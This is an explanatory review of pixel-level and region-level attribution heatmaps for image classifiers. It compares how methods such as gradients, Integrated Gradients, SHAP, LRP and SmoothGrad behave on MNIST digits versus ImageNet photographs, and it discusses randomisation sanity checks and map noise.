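# Do image explanations validated on MNIST stay interpretable on ImageNet?

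## What are pixel-level and region-level explanations, and how do MNIST and ImageNet differ?

An attribution map, or heatmap, scores each part of an input image by how much it contributed to an image classifier's output. Engineers and scientists use these maps to check what a neural network relied on when it labelled a photograph "fireboat" or an X-ray "pneumonia". A pixel-level explanation scores every pixel separately, while a region-level explanation gives one score to each group of pixels, such as a cell in a grid. Researchers have tested many of these methods on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits from the 1990s. Most practical classifiers work on richer images, which researchers usually represent with ImageNet, a benchmark of natural photographs in a thousand classes. A method that produces clear and correct maps for digits may not do so for photographs.

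### Class scores and baseline values

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. A final step called softmax usually turns the scores $f_c$ into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. Attribution methods mostly explain the raw score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they were generating images to fit a class. They noted that the probability of "dog" can go up merely because the scores of other classes go down. A map of the probability would therefore mix evidence for the dog with evidence against the other classes.

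To say that a pixel contributed something, one has to compare the image with a version in which the pixel is absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) derives this from the way people assign blame, which always involves imagining the cause absent. A network cannot process an image with a missing pixel, so the pixel needs a replacement value, called the baseline value. The paper uses a black image, to which object-recognition networks give a score near zero, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines a baseline in those terms.

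*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compares three other ways to replace pixels, each of which has drawbacks. Using the dataset's mean value barely changes a pixel that was already close to the mean. Mean and random values both tend to add fine, artificial detail, and the resulting image may look so unlike the training images that the network's output becomes arbitrary. Blurring avoids this problem, but it can leave the information it was meant to remove.

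### Five ways to score a pixel

Write $f(x)$ for the score of the class in question and $x'$ for the baseline image. The simplest method takes the slope of the score with respect to each pixel, the gradient:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. If $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the weight $w_i$ measures how strongly pixel $i$ affects the score. The gradient of a deep network at $x$ gives the weights of the linear function that approximates the network near $x$. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest of the three colour values for colour images. A single backward pass produces the whole map.

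A slope measures the effect of a tiny change, which is not the same as what the pixel has contributed. Gradient × input gets nearer to a contribution by multiplying the slope by the pixel's value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this product is exactly the amount that the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network it can go badly wrong wherever the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy case with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2 the score climbs from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond $x = 1$. The slope at 2 is therefore zero, and the input gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

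$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. For any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, the pixel scores likewise add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 calls to the network approximate the integral well enough.

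Occlusion uses no slopes at all. It covers a part $R$ of the image with the baseline value and records how far the score falls:

$$a_R = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across ImageNet photographs and measured the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's prediction changed to "tennis ball". The square can be as small as one pixel, but Gevaert and colleagues note that deleting one pixel removes very little information while its neighbours are intact. Researchers therefore have to choose a size. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and found that 35×35, large enough to cover an entire MNIST image, was a good compromise between sharpness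 and smoothness.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the pixels are the players. Let $F$ be the set of all pixels and $v(T)$ the score when only the pixels in $T$ are present. Then

$$a_i = \sum_{T \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|! \, (|F| - |T| - 1)!}{|F|!} \big[ v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T) \big]$$

Pixel $i$'s attribution is the average change in the score when that pixel is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the pixels one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that among explanations that add up one attribution per feature, only this rule has all three of these properties: the attributions sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes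 more.

Uniqueness of this kind does not determine which map is right. For example, with $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in $f$ to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. So a real classifier has no reference heatmap to check the others against, which is much of the reason heatmaps are hard to evaluate.

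The methods also differ in how much computation they need. An exact Shapley calculation covers every subset of pixels, about $10^{236}$ of them for an MNIST digit. For a 224×224 photograph, the number of subsets has about 15,000 digits. Sampling a few random pixel orders reduces the computation, but each order still takes one run of the network per pixel, or 784 runs for the digit and 50,176 for the photograph.

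### Scoring regions instead

Region-level methods score groups of pixels. LIME scores superpixels, which are small connected patches of similar pixels. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid inside the network and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The formulas for occlusion and Shapley values apply unchanged when each "player" is a patch, and there are far fewer players. A pixel map can also be turned into a region map by averaging the pixel scores within each patch. Another reason to use regions is readability. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) introduces Grad-CAM right after noting that raw pixel-level maps tend to be noisy.

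### The two datasets in numbers

| | MNIST | ImageNet, as researchers usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | 28×28, grey | 224×224, colour |
| Pixels | 784 | 50,176 |
| Input values | 784 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Content | one centred digit on a uniform background | natural scenes with clutter and texture |

A photograph thus has 64 times as many pixels as a digit and 192 times as many input values. The layout also differs. Each MNIST digit is scaled to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, with its centre of mass in the middle of the frame, so the object is always alone and in the same place. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and researchers shrink and crop them to a square. Objects appear at any scale, next to other objects and in front of backgrounds that also carry information. Zeiler and Fergus found a feature in their network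 that responded to the grass behind a set of dissimilar objects.

Classes are also harder to tell apart on ImageNet than on MNIST. A small area can determine an MNIST digit's class. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that adding one short line can turn a 6 into an 8. A plain linear classifier, whose weights anyone can inspect, gets roughly 88% of the test digits right, and good neural networks misclassify well under 1%. ImageNet has many classes that resemble one another, such as dog breeds, and two breeds may differ in coat texture or muzzle shape in ways that few people could name. The network that Simonyan and colleagues explained in 2013 ranked the right class first for only about 60% of photographs. Later networks are far more accurate, though the classes are just as similar.

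### Faithful, readable and useful

"Interpretable" covers at least three qualities. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. Readability is how well a person can understand the explanation. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps a person do a task, such as predicting the model's next answer.

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model and still be unreadable. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Explanations* that a neural network can always be explained completely by listing every parameter and operation. For ResNet, a common ImageNet classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations for a single image. The list would be accurate, but nobody could learn from it why the network chose "Pomeranian". For a very small model, such a list might be enough, and Lundberg and Lee likewise say that a simple model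 is its own best explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also warn that a vivid picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it reflects the model. That feeling doesn't make the picture useful, either. A viewer may see at a glance that a map highlights the dog's head and still not know which other dogs the network will mislabel. Only an experiment with people can show whether a map helps them predict such errors. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, gathered 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications.

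### Why researchers start with digits

Training a classifier on MNIST takes little computation. Gevaert and colleagues needed only two convolutional layers and one small hidden layer, whereas Zeiler and Fergus trained their ImageNet network for about 12 days on one graphics card. Pretrained networks have since removed most of the training work, but not the computation needed to test explanations. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), a study of how easily researchers can skew faithfulness scores, uses 1,000 MNIST images but only 100 from ImageNet, because larger images take more computation. Its ImageNet averages therefore rest on a tenth as many images, even though the photographs vary far more than MNIST's digits.

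Digits also make clear illustrations, since every reader knows which strokes form an 8. *Embedded Encoder-Decoder in Convolutional Networks Towards Explainable AI* (2020) follows the usual progression. It presents MNIST heatmaps as a first success that justifies larger experiments, but those go no further than CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two sets of small colour images. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) still tests a new explanation method on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 3 and 8, and on equally small pictures of clothing.

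Simonyan and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus demonstrated their explanation methods on ImageNet from the start, so the field did not develop entirely on digits. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that heatmap evaluations commonly focus on large datasets like ImageNet. Surveys differ on which dataset is used more. Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren (2024), in *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited*, catalogued 542 visualisation techniques and found MNIST the most popular dataset, with 57 uses against 29 for ImageNet. In a smaller sample of 52 papers, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet* (2023) counted nine that used ImageNet and six that used MNIST. Both surveys cover visual tools for machine learning in general, so neither gives the share of heatmap papers that test only on digits.

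*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews how 312 papers validated the explanation methods they introduced, for images or any other kind of data. The papers appeared at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few chosen examples. About 58% included a quantitative test, and 22% included a study with users. Papers that measured only one quality of an explanation often measured whether it matched what people expect to see, which doesn't test whether it is faithful to the model.

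*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) later reported a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 explainable-AI papers found in a database search, it could confirm a human study in 128, or 0.7%. This is a lower bound, because the search identified candidate human studies by phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and so missed papers that reported their user study only in the body. One in five is the better estimate for work at leading conferences, which still leaves most methods without any evidence that they help people.

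### What it means for a method to carry over

A method that works on MNIST can fail on ImageNet in four ways. Its explanations can become unfaithful, for example because a baseline value that erases a pen stroke does not erase fur or foliage. They can become unreadable, when 50,000 separate scores form no shape that a viewer recognises. They can be correct and clear but useless, if knowing where the evidence lies does not help anyone predict or correct the classifier. Finally, the method can require too much computation, as exact Shapley values for single pixels already do on MNIST. Researchers can measure computation, and to some extent faithfulness, with a computer alone, but they need human participants to measure readability and usefulness.

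## Why do pixel heatmaps look clear on handwritten digits?

Pixel-level heatmaps of MNIST digits usually look clean and recognisable. Much of that clarity comes from the images and would be there even if the network had learned nothing. Most of a digit image is pure black, and several popular methods always give black pixels a score of zero, so the pixels that remain form the shape of the digit.

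### Multiplying by the input redraws the digit

Take a 3×3 image with a white stroke (ones) down the middle column and black (zeros) elsewhere. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the class score at that pixel. With an arbitrary set of slopes, the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&2\\-4&2&5\\1&3&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\0&2&0\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

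where $\odot$ means multiplying cell by cell. The steepest slope, 5, belongs to a background pixel and disappears from the map. A network with quite different slopes gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}-2&4&1\\3&-1&-3\\5&2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\0&-1&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The sign differs between the two networks at two of the three stroke pixels, yet both maps show a vertical line. Gradient × input will produce that line for any network, trained or not. So will Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which is zero wherever the image is black.

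Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can share this property. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and included MNIST among their demonstrations. LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a share. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a common variant approximates gradient × input on networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. On such a network, if black is stored as zero, this variant gives the background little or no relevance, so the digit's outline appears in the heatmap because it is already in the image.

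Plain gradients are not multiplied by the image, so for a linear model with random weights the gradient map is white noise. Adebayo and colleagues show that convolutional networks behave differently, using a very small one that slides a single 3×3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights applied to it at filter positions where the result was positive. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of positive and zero results around it, and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. Even a random filter therefore produces a map that traces edges, and on MNIST the only edges are the outline of the digit.

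### What else makes digits easy

Black is a natural baseline value for handwriting because painting over part of a stroke with it leaves an image that still looks like pen marks on an empty page. On photographs, a black baseline can miss dark objects entirely. Lundberg and Lee relied on this property of handwriting when they demonstrated SHAP, their family of methods for approximating Shapley values, on an MNIST network. They erased pixels from an 8 to turn it into a 3, and any reader can check the result by looking at it.

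The stroke is also the whole object, and the picture contains nothing else that the network should use, so a map that highlights the stroke looks right. MNIST pixels are also larger when images are printed at the same size. In an image five centimetres wide, an MNIST pixel is almost two millimetres across, while a pixel of a 224×224 photograph is less than a quarter of a millimetre. A reader can therefore pick out a single high-scoring pixel on the digit and see which stroke it belongs to.

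Finally, a reader can point to where a stroke is missing. An open-topped 4 turns into a 9 when a line closes the gap at the top, so the empty gap is evidence for "4". If black is stored as zero, gradient × input cleans up the heatmap by giving the black background a score of zero, but this also hides the evidence in the gap. If black is stored as −1 instead, the gap can get a nonzero score.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, designed a method that does mark absent strokes. They avoid baseline values and ask how small a change to a chosen set of pixels $S$ is enough to change the predicted class:

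$$\epsilon_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ gets a different class and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

If $S$ contains the pixels that matter, a small change to them is enough to alter the model's answer. The Greedy-AS algorithm builds $S$ in steps. At each step it estimates how much each remaining pixel would contribute alongside random groups of other pixels, to find pixels that matter only in combination. It can add a black pixel as easily as a white one if brightening the black pixel would alter the answer.

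Hsieh and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with other methods on MNIST. The other methods mainly marked white pixels, and SHAP and single-pixel deletion were less noisy than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Greedy-AS also marked empty areas, such as places in one example where white pixels would turn a 7 into a 4 or a 0. It can also explain why the network classified an image as one digit rather than another. To explain why a 7 was not classified as a 9, it marked the upper left, where an extra stroke would close the loop. To explain why a 7 was not classified as a 2, it marked the lower right, where a 2 has its horizontal base.

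The change needed, averaged over 100 digits and summed over different sizes of $S$, was 82.8 for Greedy-AS, 91.7 for plain gradients, 101.5 for SHAP and 193.8 for randomly ordered pixels. Lower is better, but Greedy-AS was built to minimise this quantity, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the pictures. Hsieh and colleagues say that other methods, including LRP, also capture absent features.

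On ImageNet, where similar breeds lack such easily named differences, Greedy-AS mainly marks the animal itself, such as the face of a Maltese dog.

### Randomising the network to test the picture

If a heatmap would look much the same for an untrained network, its appearance is no evidence that it explains the trained one. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests.

The weight-randomisation test replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and moving down until all of them are random. After each step, the researchers recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the learned weights in the others. They ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier they divided into 17 blocks, and on small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28-pixel pictures of clothing.

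The label-randomisation test trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it had memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training set, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran this test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on ImageNet.

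They measured similarity with Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the scores. They also measured visual similarity with SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges.

| Method | With random weights | With random training labels |
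|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | signs become unrelated, outline of the object stays | signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changes | map changes, but still covers most of the digit |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. It failed the weight test on every network and dataset. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

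The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input depended on how the maps were compared. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible in both maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. Rank correlation also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone judging by eye would have concluded that the explanation had survived, even though the network's positive and negative evidence had been scrambled. Grad-CAM passed overall, but by SSIM on ImageNet its maps were among those that changed least, along with those of the two guided methods.

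Adebayo and colleagues traced the bird that remained visible to the multiplication described above. When they multiplied ImageNet photographs by random vectors instead of gradients, the image still dominated the product. The effect therefore occurs beyond digits, but they found it especially strong on sparse images like MNIST's, where the background is zero. They warn that an analyst could mistake the digit maps of a network trained on random labels for legitimate explanations.

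They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model and so provides a control heatmap. Some of the explanations looked strikingly similar to it. Leavitt and Morcos add that viewers miss the problem because human eyes are drawn to edges. A map that emphasises edges will therefore tend to match what a person considers important, whatever the network did.

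### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already disputed an earlier workshop version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In their reply, *A Note about* (2018), they blamed the preprocessing. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the scores before correlating them and included all the pixels that are zero by construction, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image.

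In the 3×3 example, the two maps without signs have a rank correlation of 0.93 over all nine pixels, because their six shared zeros count as agreement, but −0.5 over the three stroke pixels alone. With signs, the correlation over all nine pixels is −0.34.

Sundararajan and Taly found the same pattern for Integrated Gradients on 50 MNIST digits. As they randomised the network, the unsigned correlation stayed near 1, while the signed correlation fell to 0. When they left out black pixels, the unsigned correlation settled at around 0.4. To explain this remaining correlation, they multiplied digits by random vectors and got 0.42. Differences in brightness within the stroke are therefore enough to make two meaningless maps correlate that much.

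This reply refutes the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the weights, and the later paper by Adebayo and colleagues also reports signed correlations. The reply's defence of the heatmaps as pictures is weaker. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and in their examples the trained network's map then covers whole strokes while the randomised one looks disjointed. But they say more work is needed on how viewers interpret such differences, and they do not claim to have shown that the maps are trustworthy.

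In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of task in these checks, which compare the maps of trained and random networks. A digit is the only thing in its image, so the map of a random network that responds to the image at all may show the digit, as a correct map of a trained network would. The two maps then match even though the method is not at fault. ImageNet photographs with one centred object may cause the same problem.

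They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from the obvious one. In one, half the MNIST images lost their bottom half, and the network had to classify each image as complete or incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and a second to recognise the digit. A third task paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. In the examples shown, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the object that determined the label, and their maps differed from a random network's.

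So guided backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least when the task requires the network to ignore part of the image, and the original verdict needs correcting. But Yona and Greenfeld accept that on standard MNIST the guided maps for trained and random networks are nearly the same, so a viewer cannot use them to tell a trained digit classifier from a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test's scoring in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped invent LRP, which tends to do badly on the test. They prove that statistically independent noise gets close to the best possible SSIM score, because SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together and independent noise maps don't. A method that returned random noise would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks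 resemble noise, which may partly explain why they pass the test.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should survive some randomisation. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can recover that information, so the lake should stay blank in the map. When they randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the lake and grass unmarked. ResNets preserve even more of the map because some of their connections carry signals past the randomised layers. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test, but clearly better when the researchers blurred the highest-scored regions and measured how far the output fell. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether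 a method responds to the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that do.

### Where the dispute stands

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, to remove the advantage of noisy methods. The other replaces similarity with a measure of how much the entropy of the scores rises once every layer is random. Entropy here is roughly how evenly the scores spread over their range of values.

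None of the ten methods was consistently best across MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. The entropy version reversed the original order by ranking guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. In some settings, a purely random map even beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP. All ten methods' maps changed to some degree, however, so they all passed the simple yes-or-no test.

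Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests for reliability, from 0 to 1, by checking whether they gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. Averaged over four groups of explanation methods, the entropy version raised reliability from 0.57 to 0.68 on MNIST, but reliability stayed at 0.62 on ImageNet, where the average also covered two networks.

Researchers still use weight randomisation in 2026, mostly in the limited role that Binder and colleagues left for it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for a task. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps at each stage of randomisation using rank correlation and HOG, but omits SSIM because it can stay misleadingly high. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one of several diagnostics,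 and reports that a new LRP-style method keeps a rank correlation of about 1.00 when the last three layers of VGG-16 are randomised.

The choice of similarity measure can reverse the conclusion of a randomisation test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, the classifier's built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original after all the weights were randomised, which would suggest that the map doesn't depend on them. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 11%, about what chance would give.

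Researchers also haven't settled what it means when a heatmap changes little after some of the model's weights are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on classifying crop diseases, found that SmoothGrad maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final classifier was randomised, and 0.81 after the last feature block was randomised too. Grad-CAM's correlation was down to 0.39 after the classifier alone was randomised. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, because much of its map reflects low-level image structure rather than anything the classifier learned. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests that some of this similarity could be legitimate, since the lower layers still had their trained weights. SmoothGrad's correlation did fall to 0.32 once earlier blocks were also randomised.

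*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, adds a control for the redrawing effect by comparing each map with the input as well as with the map from a randomised model. On MNIST, comparing the map with the input would detect a heatmap that is little more than a copy of the digit.

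## Why do pixel heatmaps become hard to read on natural photographs?

Pixel-level heatmaps of photographs often look like speckle. High scores fall on dots scattered across the object and background, and neighbouring pixels get very different scores. Newer methods still have this problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces predictions back to pixels in training images, describes its unsmoothed maps as often dominated by noise. Maps that mark only a few pixels can also be hard to see. In a comparison of several methods on an ImageNet photograph, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) warned in *Neural Networks Decoded* that readers might need a high-resolution screen for the SHAP and LRP maps.

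Pixel heatmaps become hard to read on natural photographs partly because the networks' gradients are irregular and partly because of the photographs themselves. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, any colour can belong to the object, and the background can also be evidence for the class.

### Slopes that jump between neighbouring pixels

A function can have steep slopes without changing much. Take $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The sine term changes the output by at most 0.001, but the slope is $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000x)$, which can go from 11 to −9 when $x$ changes by about 0.0003. A gradient map records this slope, so two almost identical inputs can get scores with opposite signs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that in image classifiers, too, the slope at a pixel fluctuates sharply between images that look the same to a person.

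Some of the fluctuation comes from the steps in which a network shrinks the image. One way to shrink it is a convolution with a stride of 2, which moves its filter two pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies such a convolution to a uniform image, using a 2×2 filter with weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1. The filter positions don't overlap, so each pixel meets only one weight. The gradient of the summed output therefore repeats the filter across the image, as in this corner:

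$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every pixel has the same colour, but a quarter of them get the opposite sign from the rest.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, also makes heatmaps harder to read. If a block holds 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the 0.9 gets the whole slope and the other three get zero. Average-pooling would give each of them a quarter. When the two largest values in a block are nearly equal, a tiny change in brightness can move the entire slope from one to the other.

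*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine-grained variation, or speckle, heatmaps contain, averaging over 1,000 images. Gradient-based maps had more than maps from methods that only alter the image and record the output. In ResNet50, the variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, and replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly changed the pattern. So the network's architecture produces some of the speckle, regardless of what the network has learned.

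Network depth makes the problem worse. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier. Gradients in irrelevant background areas were fairly small in the upper layers but grew through repeated multiplication on the way down to the pixels. A digit classifier with two convolutional layers has far fewer steps at which noise can build up.

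### Averaging and filtering the noise

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x+\eta_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

In the sine example, the swings cancel and the average approaches 1, the slope of the overall trend. Averaging $n$ copies divides the random error by the square root of $n$, so 50 copies reduce it about sevenfold but require 50 gradient calculations. *SmoothGrad* recommends about 50 copies and noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, published eight years later, uses nearly the same settings.

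The added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid colours, so part of the average comes from inputs that could not be real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that such inputs account for up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map, and chooses the noise to limit their contribution.

FORGrad, a method from Muzellec and colleagues, removes noise directly from the gradient by deleting its finest patterns and keeping the coarser ones. The cut-off is chosen for each combination of network and explanation method. They measured faithfulness with two tests, one that adds pixels to a blank image and one that removes them from the full image, both starting with the highest-scored pixels. The faithfulness score is the first result minus the second. On 1,280 ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet50, filtering raised this score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients, from 0.24 to 0.31 for Integrated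 Gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. It did not improve the score for two methods that combine squared gradients or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image.

These gains call for some caution because Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same score, though on other images. A second faithfulness measure hardly changed, which they attribute to its bias towards fine detail. They also found that the filtered gradient predicted the network's output for slightly altered images almost as well as the full gradient, so discarding the fine patterns may lose little information. In their example, gradient × input worked best with a cut-off of 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering. At that cut-off, the map consists of broad patches and hardly distinguishes individual pixels.

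Filtering had a weaker effect on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that something other than pooling may be involved there, but they don't identify the cause.

Integrated Gradients has a noise problem of its own. Along its straight path from the baseline image to the photograph, coarse shapes and fine texture fade in at the same rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, argue that fine texture sets off erratic slopes early on the path, and that these accumulate as speckle. They split the difference between photograph and baseline into components with a singular value decomposition:

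$$x - x' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The components with large $\sigma_i$ usually contain the main shapes, so the new path adds those shapes first and the fine detail later. The pixel scores still add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. The maps were cleaner on several sets of images, but according to the paper, an orderly path does not by itself make an explanation more faithful.

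### Nearly identical images with different maps

If tiny changes to an image can alter its slopes, they can alter its heatmap as well. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation should stay roughly constant for very similar inputs. Otherwise a person can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next, slightly different image. They measure instability with a local Lipschitz estimate. Writing $a(x)$ for the map of image $x$, it is

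$$\hat L(x_i) = \max_{x_j \in B_\epsilon(x_i)} \frac{\|a(x_i)-a(x_j)\|_2}{\|x_i-x_j\|_2}$$

where $B_\epsilon(x_i)$ contains the images within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x_i$. If two images 0.1 apart have maps 2 apart, the ratio is 20. The gradient map of a linear model gets 0, since its slopes are the same everywhere. No particular value counts as good, so the estimate serves only to compare methods.

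For each of 100 MNIST test digits, the researchers searched for the nearby image that changed the explanation most, with a limit of 200 explanations per digit, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. All the methods were unstable, and LIME was the worst. Random noise also changed a digit's maps considerably, while the probability of its class barely moved. The LIME and occlusion maps changed most, although both methods can score whole regions, so scoring regions does not guarantee stability.

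The search took too much computation to repeat over a large sample of ImageNet, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran it on only a few photographs. In one, a ResNet identified a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. A barely visible edit changed the probability only to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look very different.

The dog example shows the instability clearly, but without an average over ImageNet there is no evidence that maps of photographs are less stable than maps of digits. Maps of MNIST digits were also unstable, though this may be less noticeable because several methods trace the digit's outline regardless.

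### One pixel among 50,176

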